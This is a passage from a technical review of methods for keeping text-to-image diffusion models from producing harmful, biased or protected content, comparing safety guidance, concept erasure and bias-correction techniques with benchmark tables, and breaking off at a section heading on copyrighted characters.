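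The weakest of the four recommended settings waits 15 steps and uses $s = 200$ and $\lambda = 0$. The strongest starts immediately and uses $s = 5000$ and $\lambda = 1$. At that strength, $\mu$ should be close to 1 almost everywhere, so without momentum the formula reduces to $\epsilon_\theta(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, h)]$, which is nearly equivalent to an ordinary negative prompt.

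By default, $h$ is a single text of 20 keywords, from "hate" to "cruelty", so one direction has to cover every kind of harm.

SAFREE, which Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, introduced, works mainly on the prompt's embeddings. It places the embeddings of unwanted phrases, such as "Pornography", in the columns of a matrix $C$ and computes

$$P = C\,(C^TC)^{-1}C^T$$

Multiplying an embedding $p$ by $P$ gives the part of it that the unwanted phrases can account for, and $(I - P)\,p$ is what remains.

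SAFREE finds risky words by leaving out each word of the prompt in turn, averaging the embeddings of the others and measuring the length of the part of this average that lies outside the harmful subspace. It flags a word if leaving it out makes this part more than 1% longer than it is on average when other words are left out. It replaces only the flagged words' embeddings, swapping each embedding $p$ for $(I - P)\,p$, the part outside the harmful subspace. It then projects the result back into the space of the prompt's own embeddings, which helps keep the sentence coherent.

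SAFREE uses the filtered prompt for only some of the sampling steps, and for more of them when filtering changes the prompt a lot. With the published settings, the number ranges from five to nine. Another component weakens related features in the unfinished image.

### Guidance against one harm and against all of them

In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues tested guidance that targets the wrong category or several categories at once. They took 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a set written for video generators, and changed only the guidance keywords. They used NudeNet to check the images from the sexual prompts and Q16 to check those from the violent ones. The table gives harmful rates in per cent, and the first four columns of results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

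| Guidance against | SLD, sexual prompts | SLD, violent prompts | SAFREE, sexual prompts | SAFREE, violent prompts | Stable Diffusion 3, sexual prompts | Stable Diffusion 3, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 52.8 | 67.2 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 | 72.6 | 41.0 | 50.2 | 30.4 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 | 32.6 | 34.6 | 7.8 | 33.0 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 | 68.8 | 22.0 | 40.4 | 22.8 |
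| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 | 67.6 | 31.0 | 43.8 | 33.4 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 | 41.0 | 31.0 | 13.2 | 30.2 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 18.2 | 24.0 |

With SLD, guidance against sexual content alone lowered the rate on sexual prompts by 64.0 points. Guidance against all seven categories lowered it by only 18.4 points, although its keywords include "sexual" and "nudity". The seven-category guidance worked much better on violent prompts, lowering the rate by 39.2 points, compared with 46.6 points for guidance against violence alone.

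The loss of protection on sexual prompts appeared with both keyword lists. When the keywords were just the seven category names, the rate of harmful output was 12.2% with guidance against sexual content and 42.9% with guidance against all seven categories. With 42 detailed keywords, the rates were 2.8% and 25.8%. The loss was smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, but the rate still more than doubled.

The evidence that guidance against one harm can increase another is weaker. Under guidance against hate, the rate for sexual prompts rose from 67.2% to 72.4%. That is a difference of 26 images if each prompt produced one, and chance could plausibly account for much of it. The rise was 0.2 points with the detailed keywords, and the rate fell slightly on Stable Diffusion 3. We can be more confident that guidance against hate did not meaningfully reduce the rate for sexual prompts.

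Targeting more categories of harm does not always weaken protection. On violent prompts, SLD did better when it targeted hate and sexual content together than when it targeted either alone. SLD's strongest setting also worked well when Chen and colleagues used it against nudity, violence and horror together.

### How safety directions can cancel

A combined direction could protect well against violence but poorly against sexual content, as a small example shows. Suppose a direction has only two numbers, the first for how sexual it makes a picture and the second for how violent. Let the harmful directions be $(1, 0)$ for sexual content, $(0, 1)$ for violence and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ for hate. Safety guidance subtracts either one of these directions or their average.

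| Direction subtracted | Change in sexual content | Change in violence |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Violence, (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Hate, (−0.6, 0.8) | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| Average of the three, (0.13, 0.6) | −0.13 | −0.6 |

The directions for hate and violence are similar, so they reinforce each other when averaged. The directions for hate and sexual content are partly opposed, so subtracting the average gives little protection against sexual content. Subtracting the hate direction alone makes the picture more sexual.

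Xiang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Stable Diffusion's noise predictions. At each sampling step, they compared the direction from the full keyword list with the direction from each category. Their "retention ratio" equals the cosine of the angle between the two. On sexual prompts, the sexual direction had a notably low ratio, and all the ratios fluctuated from step to step.

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) encodes all its keywords as one text instead of averaging a separate direction for each. The network's response to that text may differ from the average of its responses to the individual words. How many keywords cover each harm may also matter. In SLD's default list, about seven of the 20 keywords concern violence or physical suffering, while only "sexual" and "nudity" are plainly sexual.

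SAFREE may have got worse because its search for risky words became less sensitive. Once the harmful subspace covers many topics, leaving one sexual word out of the prompt may no longer lengthen the part of the embedding outside the subspace enough for SAFREE to flag the word. Cancellation doesn't explain the decline here either, because adding columns to $C$ enlarges the subspace, so the projection $(I - P)$ removes at least as much of each embedding as before.

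### Choosing one category at each step

Xiang and colleagues propose a remedy called Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), which applies only one category's guidance at a time. Combined with SLD, it adds two calculations to each sampling step:

1. The network predicts the noise for each category's keywords. Subtracting the prediction without a prompt gives a harmful direction $g_i$ for each category, and the same subtraction for the user's prompt gives $g_p$.
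2. CASG selects the category whose direction is closest to the prompt's:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \frac{g_i \cdot g_p}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

SLD then runs as usual with only the keywords of category $i^*$. The selected category can change from one step to the next as the image forms.

With SAFREE, CASG selects the category whose subspace leaves the smallest remainder of the prompt, $\|(I - P_i)\,p\|$. This rule may favour categories with long keyword lists, because a larger subspace tends to leave a smaller remainder for any prompt.

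The next table gives the percentage of harmful images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, with SLD at its strongest setting. An image counted as harmful if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it.

| Prompt set | Unprotected | SLD | SLD with CASG | SAFREE | SAFREE with CASG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 42.2 | 12.7 | 10.2 | 20.0 | 18.9 |
| T2VSafetyBench | 58.3 | 25.2 | 9.8 | 41.5 | 37.5 |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 52.3 | 15.7 | 9.8 | 24.2 | 17.5 |
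| CoProV2 | 28.2 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 11.8 |

CASG improved both methods on every set. It left SLD's quality scores almost unchanged, including a CLIPScore about two points below the unprotected model's.

Most of SLD's benefit on I2P came from sexual content, where the rate fell from about 15.7% to 6.1%. The harassment rate barely changed, from about 10.2% to 10.1%. This fits the idea that the full keyword list mainly weakens protection against sexual content, but Q16's false alarms could also hide real improvements in the other categories.

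CASG's largest gain, 15.4 points on T2VSafetyBench, depends heavily on the keywords. When Xiang and colleagues replaced SLD's keywords with synonyms, the share of harmful images fell from 25.2% to 14.8% with plain SLD and was 10.6% with CASG. The synonyms alone thus gave about two thirds of the reduction that CASG had given with the original keywords. With more abstract keywords, 18.9% of images were still harmful under CASG.

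A simpler alternative is to have a language model classify the prompt once and apply the matching guidance throughout generation. With GPT-4o as the classifier, SLD's rate was 12.3% on T2VSafetyBench, close to CASG's, but 20.1% on Unsafe Diffusion, worse than SLD without a classifier. Xiang and colleagues attribute such failures to ambiguous prompts and the fixed choice of category.

When applied to SLD, CASG needs an extra noise prediction for each category, so covering seven categories raised the time per image from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds on an H100 graphics card. CASG slowed SAFREE by less than a tenth of a second, because SAFREE's calculation involves only the prompt. Pictures that are both sexual and violent are also difficult to handle, because CASG can correct for only one of the two at any step.

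Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, avoid that restriction by choosing a correction for each part of the picture. Their method, EBSG, divides each category into narrower groups, such as blood and weapons within violence, and pairs each group with a safe alternative. Once the prompt's direction comes close enough to a harmful category's, attention maps show where each group is appearing. The sampler then adds

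$$s \sum_f M_f \odot (d_f^{\text{safe}} - d_f^{\text{harm}})$$

to the noise prediction. The mask $M_f$ marks the locations that match group $f$ best, and $d_f^{\text{safe}}$ and $d_f^{\text{harm}}$ are the directions of the safe alternative and the harmful content. Since each location belongs to only one group, opposing directions cannot cancel there. Someone does have to assemble the groups and calibrate the settings for each new category.

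### Do changes to the weights conflict too?

Kil and colleagues also directly compare guidance with weight-changing methods, which few studies do. They applied each method to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to suppress one I2P category at a time, and then all seven at once. For each category, they used the 60 prompts that Q16 rated most toxic. A vision-language model judged the images, and the table shows the average percentage it called safe or only partly unsafe. Ruined or irrelevant images counted as failures.

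| Method | What it changes | One category at a time | All seven at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | – | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| UCE | Weights | 33.8 | 35.2 |
| RECE | Weights | 37.6 | 29.1 |
| SLD, strongest setting | Sampling | 39.5 | 44.3 |
| SAFREE | Prompt embeddings and sampling | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| EBSG | Sampling | 73.6 | 73.1 |

UCE shows no conflict, but it gave no protection in the first place. RECE's score dropped by 8.5 points and ended below the unprotected model's. The combined edit may have ruined more images rather than let more harmful content through, since 46% of RECE's images in a separate test with Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts were irrelevant to the request. Kil and colleagues attribute most of SAFREE's decline to this kind of collapse, which is a different failure from the one Xiang and colleagues found.

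The averages also hide changes in individual categories. SLD improved overall when all seven categories were suppressed at once, but its score on sexual prompts fell from 86.7% to 78.3%. EBSG's average hardly changed, but its score fell 10 points on sexual prompts and rose 18 on illegal activity. Each category has only 60 prompts, so the smaller changes don't mean much.

In principle, weight changes can avoid the problem of a single shared direction. UCE gives every unwanted phrase its own target, so its edits interfere with each other only where the phrases' embeddings overlap. *HOSE* (2026), which introduces another method based on embedding directions, predicts little interference between unrelated concepts and more between related ones. Hate, harassment and violence are closely related, so they may be harder to suppress together than unrelated objects.

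The location of the edits in the network also matters. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) describes a method that erases each concept from a particular block of the model. Nudity and Van Gogh's style were in different blocks, and combining the two edited blocks preserved both erasures without further training. Churches and parachutes shared a block, and erasing them one after the other lowered the success rate for churches from 80% to 64%, while the rate for parachutes stayed near 40%. FID on five other kinds of object rose from about 50 to 67.

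Such conflicts are not inevitable, since Zheng and colleagues removed ten everyday objects from Z-Image together, although those objects were largely unrelated. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (2026) still describes earlier methods, including MACE, UCE and RECE, as insufficient for erasing large numbers of concepts. Merging LoRA modules trained for different harms can also cause interference. There is much less evidence on suppressing combinations of harms through weight changes than through guidance.

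### Harm from harmless parts

Some pictures are harmful only because they combine harmless things, none of which a safety method could reasonably erase. For example, a syringe and white powder are each harmless, but together they suggest drug use. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 51 such pairs and wrote 5,851 prompts that combine them. They counted a failure only when the picture showed both concepts and their detector flagged it as unsafe.

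| Model | Drew both concepts | Avoided the harm, all prompts | Avoided the harm when both appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 58.5% | 14.7% |
| SDXL | 76.8% | 28.5% | 6.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks safer mainly because it often fails to draw both things the prompt asks for. Newer models follow the prompt and so produce the harmful combination. The commercial model GPT-image-2 avoided the combination on 16.0% of a smaller set of 510 prompts.

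FLUX.1's figure is partly due to the researchers using its images to decide which prompts to keep in the test. Some of the pairs are also debatable. "Child" and "arcade" count as underage gambling, although a child in an arcade is an ordinary sight, and "milk" and "banana" count as sexual innuendo.

When two concepts are harmful together, erasing either one would also remove harmless pictures, so the link between them is a better target. *Erasing Concept Combination from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie et al., 2025) introduces CoGFD to target that link. A language model first builds a graph of combinations that share the unwanted theme and breaks each one into its parts. Xie and colleagues describe the training that follows as gradient ascent on the combination and gradient descent on its parts. The ascent raises the model's error when it draws the concepts together, while the descent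 keeps its error low when it draws either alone.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested CoGFD and eight other methods on SDXL with the ten pairs that had the most prompts. Five of the nine appear here, including KSCU, which avoided harmful combinations most often.

| Version of SDXL | Avoided the harm, all prompts | Avoided the harm when both appeared | Single concepts still drawn | Harmless combinations still drawn |
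|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 22.8% | 6.2% | 95.9% | 89.8% |
| ESD | 39.9% | 14.9% | 93.3% | 88.6% |
| UCE | 38.6% | 10.8% | 93.1% | 89.1% |
| RECE | 32.4% | 6.9% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| CoGFD | 37.6% | 11.8% | 95.4% | 89.6% |
| KSCU | 44.6% | 13.1% | 91.3% | 88.2% |

CoGFD is designed to preserve single concepts and harmless combinations, and it did so almost perfectly. But it prevented no more harm than ESD, and more than 60% of the prompts still produced the harmful combination. The researchers ran every method with default settings, and most of these were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so better tuning might help.

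Zhang, Liang and colleagues conclude that erasure forces a severe trade-off between safety and usefulness. Their figures for harmless combinations support this for RECE but hardly for CoGFD. CoGFD's score for drawing other pairs in the benchmark fell from 88.5% to 74.5%, but the benchmark classifies those pairs as harmful, so it is unclear how much users would lose.

Someone first has to know which combinations to erase. CoGFD's language model can add related combinations to a list, but new memes and political events keep giving harmful meanings to ordinary objects. Training may also require a lot of computation. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods often need hundreds or thousands of updates, particularly for combined concepts.

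In *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026) address a different problem despite the similar name. They aim to erase one concept from a prompt that mentions several things, even if the prompt names that concept indirectly. For example, when the target is "mammal", their method uses the dictionary database WordNet to recognise that a poodle is a mammal, and a further rule stops it from treating a baseball bat as an animal.

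They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the benchmark introduced in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025). The score for erased targets that still appeared when prompted by a more specific name fell from 29.5 to 10.0. The method could help catch indirect requests for something already on an erasure list. It would not help with the syringe and the powder, because WordNet records what kind of thing each object is, not what the two suggest together.

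## Can the same methods correct social bias?

When a safety method targets nudity, fewer nude pictures are always an improvement, but correcting social bias doesn't mean always showing fewer people of one group. The prompt "a doctor" should sometimes produce a man and sometimes a woman, while "a male doctor" should always produce a man. A correction therefore has to change the proportions when a prompt leaves gender or ethnicity open, while still following prompts that specify them.

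Erasure cannot correct social bias, because it removes a concept instead of balancing how often it appears. Erasing "man" would make male doctors rarer, but nothing in the erasure formulas would stop the decline once half the doctors were men, and prompts about fathers and grandfathers would be ruined too. The EMMA benchmark for concept erasure found that erasing a concept can even worsen bias. Model editing is more flexible, because the person editing the model chooses what it should produce instead.

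### How skewed are unmodified models?

Race had the worst score in all 15 generators that Li and colleagues tested for *T2ISafety*. They used neutral prompts about traits, appearance, activities and illnesses, and scored the results with normalised KL divergence, where 0 means all groups have equal shares and 1 means everyone belongs to one group.

| Model | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
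| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.176 | 0.286 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.162 | 0.190 | 0.366 |
| SDXL | 0.090 | 0.230 | 0.288 |
| SDXL-Lightning | 0.023 | 0.332 | 0.765 |
| Stable Diffusion 3-medium | 0.008 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
| Playground 2.5 | 0.027 | 0.160 | 0.584 |
| HunyuanDiT | 0.339 | 0.266 | 0.752 |
| PixArt-alpha | 0.168 | 0.357 | 0.833 |

A race score of 0.833 corresponds to 95% of people in one of the five groups, with the rest spread evenly over the other four. At 0.286, the largest group would have about 64%. ImageGuard labels race unreliably, so small differences in score mean little, but labelling errors probably don't explain the wide gap between PixArt-alpha and Stable Diffusion 3. Newer models are not consistently fairer. PixArt-alpha and HunyuanDiT both came out after Stable Diffusion 1.5 and do worse on all three measures.

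The gender score of 0.002 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 understates the model's gender bias. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) sorted 150 occupations into 86 that lean male and 64 that lean female. If we pool prompts like these, the opposite leanings largely cancel. Li and colleagues also left occupations out of their prompts, although gender stereotypes are strongest for occupations in most of this literature.

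For each occupation, Shen and colleagues measured the same model's gender gap, which is the difference between the men's share and the women's share. The gap is 0 when the shares are equal and 1 when only one gender appears. They found an average of 0.67, equivalent to a split of about 83 to 17. The UCE and ACE experiments use the same measure under other names, so we can compare their figures directly.

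### Moving a profession towards balance

To erase a concept, UCE replaces its output with that of a harmless phrase. To correct bias, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues keep the profession and add a little of each attribute to it:

$$v^* = W_0\,(c + \alpha_1 a_1 + \dots + \alpha_p a_p)$$

Here $c$ is the embedding of a profession such as "doctor", the $a_k$ are embeddings of attributes such as "male" and "female", and the strengths $\alpha_k$ can be positive or negative. The usual UCE formula then gives weights that produce this output.

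A fixed change to the weights can produce a mixture because each picture starts from random noise, and the edit only changes how often that noise leads to one result or the other. In a simplified model, suppose the generator draws a woman whenever $b + z > 0$, where $b$ depends on the prompt and $z$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The edit adds 1.28 to $b$ for every prompt in the table.

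| Prompt | $b$ | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strongly male profession | −1.28 | 10% | 50% |
| A slightly male profession | −0.25 | 40% | 85% |
| The first profession, with "male" in the prompt | −4 | under 0.01% | 0.3% |

The edit balances the first profession and barely affects the prompt that asks for a man, as intended. But the same strength badly overcorrects the second profession. Very skewed professions are also riskier to correct. One that starts at 1% women needs a shift of 2.33, after which about 5% of the pictures for the "male" prompt would show a woman.

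Each profession therefore needs its own strengths, and UCE finds them by trial:

1. The current model generates sample pictures for each profession, and CLIP classifies the people in them.
2. If every group's share is within five percentage points of its target, the profession moves to the preserve list, so that later edits leave it alone.
3. Otherwise the code sets each strength to $\alpha_k = \eta\,(\text{desired share} - \text{current share})$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and solves the formula again.

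If "doctor" gives 11% women and the target is 50%, the strength is $0.39\eta$ for "female" and $-0.39\eta$ for "male". The published algorithm instead subtracts the target from the observed share, which would strengthen the skew if $\eta$ is positive.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues corrected gender bias for 35 professions in Stable Diffusion and generated 250 pictures of each. The average gender gap fell from 0.67 to 0.22, which is roughly a 61 to 39 split. The older editing method TIME reached 0.44, or 0.31 after they added a preserve list, so protecting the professions already corrected seems to matter a good deal. When they combined the correction with erasing artists' styles and nudity in one edit, the gap was 0.27. This is encouraging for handling several risks in one model, although the test covered only gender.

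"Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models" (UCE) gives example images for race instead of measurements, because both CLIP and people often misjudge race from pictures. This problem also affects the method. UCE's loop stops when the classifier reports the desired share of each group, so a classifier that misjudges race would make it stop at the wrong point.

Attributes also interact, so correcting one can skew another. The same researchers found that the prompt "a black person" produced 48% men, while "a native american person" produced 96%. If a model draws equal numbers of men and women, and an edit makes a fifth of the people Native American while the rest stay balanced, the overall share of men rises to 59%. Ordinary adjectives can also skew gender. "Person" produced 50% men and "successful person" 88%, so correcting a list of professions would not necessarily correct phrases like "successful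 person".

### ACE and the five professions

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, try to correct bias without disturbing anything else. UCE balances its edits against its preserve list, so preserved prompts can still shift slightly. ACE multiplies the change $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$ with $P\,T_0 = 0$, where the columns of $T_0$ are the embeddings to preserve. It follows that

$$(W + \Delta P)\,T_0 = W\,T_0$$

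so the preserved prompts give exactly the same outputs as before. The edit can use only the directions that no preserved prompt occupies, and a long, varied preserve list leaves few of them.

Wang and colleagues tested gender on five professions, the same five for which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues had published individual results.

| Profession | Unedited | UCE, original study | UCE, rerun for *ACE* | ACE |
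|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Analyst | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Sheriff | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

ACE beats the rerun of UCE, mostly on analysts and doctors, but hardly improves on UCE's original figures. With 250 pictures, even a perfectly balanced model would show an average gap of about 0.05 by chance. The five professions may also be unusually easy, since UCE averaged 0.13 on them and 0.22 on all 35.

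ACE may have a larger advantage in what it leaves intact, but the bias test doesn't measure that. Wang and colleagues describe their correction as erasing the "dominant concepts", which could break prompts that ask for men. Ratios for neutral prompts can't be used to tell whether it did.

### Training towards a target mix

Shen and colleagues train on the proportions directly. In each round, the model generates a batch of pictures from one prompt, and a classifier $h$ estimates the gender or race of each face. The code then draws a set of labels from the target distribution and matches them to the pictures so that the pictures need to change as little as possible overall. If nine of ten doctors look male and five of the labels are "female", the code tends to assign those labels to the faces that look least male.

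Because the labels are random, the code averages over many such draws. Each picture $x_i$ gets its most frequent label $y_i$, with a confidence $c_i$ equal to how often it received that label. Training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in K} \log p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures in the batch, and $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier $h$ gives to the label $y_i$, so the sum is large when the classifier disagrees with the labels. The set $K$ contains only the pictures whose confidence $c_i$ reaches a threshold. This excludes pictures whose label kept changing. Further terms keep each picture close to the original model's version and keep the faces realistic.

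They trained a LoRA on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. Each race figure below is the difference between two groups, averaged over every pair of the four groups. The highest possible value is 0.5, so the original model's 0.42 is close to the worst score.

| Version | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| UCE, for gender | 0.59 | 0.43 |
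| UCE, for race | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| UCE, for both | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuning, for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuning, for race | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning, for both | 0.16 | 0.09 |

UCE's 0.59 is much higher than the 0.22 in its own study. The choice of occupations may explain much of this, because UCE tunes a separate strength for each profession on its list and has none for other professions. Shen and colleagues' method had to learn something more general to work on unfamiliar occupations. It also worked, though less well, on 40 captions with richer wording, such as a philosopher reading in an oil painting. Its gender gap on these was 0.32, compared with 0.51 for UCE.

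Correcting only gender or only race did not correct the other, and training for race alone left gender more skewed than before. Balancing both reduced the share of older people from 20.2% to 14.7%. When Shen and colleagues added a target of 25% for age, the share rose to 24.8%. Bias correction therefore has to include every attribute that matters, because the ones left out can get worse.

The experiments also show a weakness of training against a classifier. Changing only the U-Net gave a gender gap of 0.22, about the same as changing the text encoder, but some faces had damaged skin texture. The classifier assigned other faces to one gender when they looked to people like the other. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend changing the text encoder or adding a few trained tokens to the prompt. Adding five such tokens reduced the gap to 0.24.

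### Deciding one picture at a time

*Fair Diffusion* gets its mixture more simply. For each picture, the code randomly chooses whether to steer sampling towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. The steering extends classifier-free guidance and doesn't change the model's weights. Equal probabilities target equal shares, and other probabilities target other ratios, so there is no need to search for the strength at which a profession balances.

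Friedrich and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with their 150 occupations. The median share of women came within four percentage points of 50%, both for the occupations that had leaned male and for those that had leaned female. Individual occupations still varied, and "dishwasher" was especially difficult because the word also means a kitchen appliance.

A lookup table of biased concepts determines when the method tosses the coin. Shen and colleagues object that the method can't help with occupations missing from the table. But a table is easier to inspect and correct than a retrained text encoder. When Friedrich and colleagues added genders beyond male and female to the instructions, they got what they call "fragile behavior", and their classifier recognised only two genders. The UCE and Shen studies report the same restriction.

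### Newer models

Recent generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 process text and images in the same attention layers, so they lack the separate cross-attention matrices that UCE and ACE edit. Several methods avoid this problem by changing only the text representation. *LightFair* (2025) corrects the text encoder and was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. *FairImagen* (2025) changes the prompt's embeddings after encoding, and its gender and race scores sometimes diverged when it corrected both biases at once.

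Correcting only the text may not be enough in these models. In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Stable Diffusion 3 on a prompt that named an occupation but no gender or race, and on versions with a stereotypical or an opposite attribute added. Early in generation, the text features of the neutral prompt moved closer to those of the stereotypical one. The researchers interpret this as a loop in which the emerging picture influences the text features, which then influence the picture.

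Their method, FairFlow, works on the picture side. To find the layers that matter, they took two prompts that differed only in gender or race, copied one layer's picture features from the second run into the first, and checked how far the result moved towards the second picture. Four layers stood out in FLUX.1-dev and six in Stable Diffusion 3. For each of these layers and each attribute, they trained a vector $c$, which the code adds to the picture features $h$ during the early part of sampling:

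$$\tilde{h} = \frac{\|h\|}{\|h + \alpha c\|}\,(h + \alpha c)$$

The fraction restores the features to their original length, which limits the damage to the picture. A developer sets the ratio by choosing how often to apply each vector, much like the coin flip in *Fair Diffusion*.

The next table gives fairness scores for 100 occupations not used in training. A score of 1 means all groups appear equally often, and 0 means only one group appears. For two genders, the score equals one minus the gender gap.

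| Method | FLUX.1-dev, gender | FLUX.1-dev, race | Stable Diffusion 3, gender | Stable Diffusion 3, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.244 | 0.464 | 0.648 | 0.468 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.486 | 0.254 | 0.300 | 0.174 |
| FairImagen | 0.236 | 0.224 | 0.173 | 0.218 |
| BiasNeuron | 0.276 | 0.245 | 0.128 | 0.160 |
| FairFlow | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.597 | 0.656 |

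The unmodified models have gender gaps of about 0.9, compared with 0.67 for the older Stable Diffusion versions. The occupations and classifiers differ, but these results give no sign that the gap has narrowed as generators have improved. BiasNeuron, the only method here that changes the weights, had almost no effect on Stable Diffusion 3.

FairFlow's 0.600 may be better than it looks. The researchers made six pictures per prompt, and if they scored each prompt separately, a generator that picked men and women by coin toss would average only about 0.69. The comparison with Fair Diffusion is less certain, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe their version of Fair Diffusion as adding instructions to the prompt, whereas the original steers the noise prediction. Their version also reduced picture quality on Stable Diffusion 3, where the MUSIQ quality score fell from 0.749 to 0.484 in the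 gender test, compared with a fall to 0.739 for FairFlow.

Choosing the layers carefully helped, but less than the emphasis on this choice might suggest. Vectors in randomly chosen layers of Stable Diffusion 3 still scored 0.430 for gender and 0.506 for race. FairFlow added 0.06 seconds per picture and hardly changed the quality of pictures generated from COCO captions. Like the other methods, it would be more convincing if it were tested on prompts that explicitly ask for a man or a woman.

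### What should the mix be?

All these methods need a target. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed work from 2022 to 2025 and found that researchers mostly aim for equal shares of each group or for real-world shares, and treat the choice as self-evident.

The argument for giving each group an equal share of pictures is that when the user hasn't asked for anyone in particular, no group should be the default. Pictures can also change what people believe. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's ideas of how common a group is, and Friedrich and colleagues hope that more varied pictures would encourage young people to enter occupations where their gender is rare. But equal shares depend on how we define the groups. Black people would make up 20% of pictures under the five racial groups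 in *T2ISafety* and 25% under the four that Shen and colleagues use, and there is no particular reason to consider either figure fair. If there are only two gender categories, the target for non-binary people is zero.

Images that match real-world shares reflect who actually does a job. If half of all pictured sheriffs are women, viewers may conclude that the occupation is already balanced. Generators also do badly by this standard. In one study that Smith and colleagues review, the generated shares for only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of those in the US workforce. But a worldwide service has no single workforce to copy, and copying one preserves whatever exclusion shaped it.

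The two sides partly agree, because generators often exaggerate the skew they learned. Smith and colleagues cite a case in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the training pictures. Friedrich and colleagues found that generated images exaggerated the training skew for 56% of the occupations they studied and reduced it for 22%. When generated images are more skewed than the real occupation, correcting them towards the real share also moves them towards equal shares.

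Friedrich and colleagues would let users choose the mix of groups, such as equal shares, a 70 to 30 split or their own country's statistics. An advertiser might deliberately over-represent a group to draw attention to discrimination. *FairGen* (2025) similarly leaves the definition of fairness to the use case and tries to meet whatever target it is given. Letting users choose takes some power away from the few companies that train large models, but, as Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge, it also lets users strengthen stereotypes. Most people will probably never change the setting, so somebody still has to choose the default.

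Smith and colleagues want researchers to justify their target and to state how large a deviation they would accept. UCE partly does this by accepting a deviation of five percentage points, and *Fair Diffusion* by accepting four. Smith and colleagues also say that a model can reach 50/50 and still serve one group worse, for example by drawing its members less accurately.

A target can also be reasonable in general but wrong for a particular prompt. In 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after a backlash over historically inaccurate pictures, including Second World War German soldiers drawn as people of colour. A prompt for such a soldier names no ethnicity, so a simple check for words like "white" or "Asian" would treat ethnicity as unspecified, even though the historical setting largely determines it.

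This kind of overcorrection is a reason to prefer methods that can be switched off for a single prompt. With *Fair Diffusion* or FairFlow, a language model could first judge whether the request leaves the choice open, and the sampler could skip the correction if it doesn't. An edit to the model's weights for the word "soldier" applies whatever century the prompt describes. The reported ratios come mostly from plain prompts about occupations, which would not expose this problem.

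## Can they keep out copyrighted characters, artists' styles and real people?

A company that wants to keep out protected characters, brands and famous people has thousands of targets, and every new film or election adds more, whereas nudity is a single target that changes little from year to year. One target can also look very different from picture to picture. Mickey Mouse, for example, appears in black and white, in colour, as a plush toy and as a person in a costume. Permission also depends on the design and on who is using it. The 1928 version of Mickey left US copyright in 2024, but Disney still owns later designs, and Disney's own artists may draw any of them.

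Erasing a name affects different kinds of material in different ways:

- Characters: the name and the design usually go together, but a user can describe the design without the name.
- Logos: the shape is fixed, but many brand names are ordinary words, such as Apple and Shell, so weakening the word would damage harmless prompts.
- Styles: copyright generally covers particular works rather than a manner of painting, so imitating a style may be lawful even when the artist objects.
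- Faces: consent matters more than copyright. Erasing names can help only people whom the model already knows, not a private person whose photographs somebody adds later through fine-tuning.
- Memorised training pictures: the model may reproduce a particular image in response to words that never mention its creator.

### How often do unprotected models draw them?

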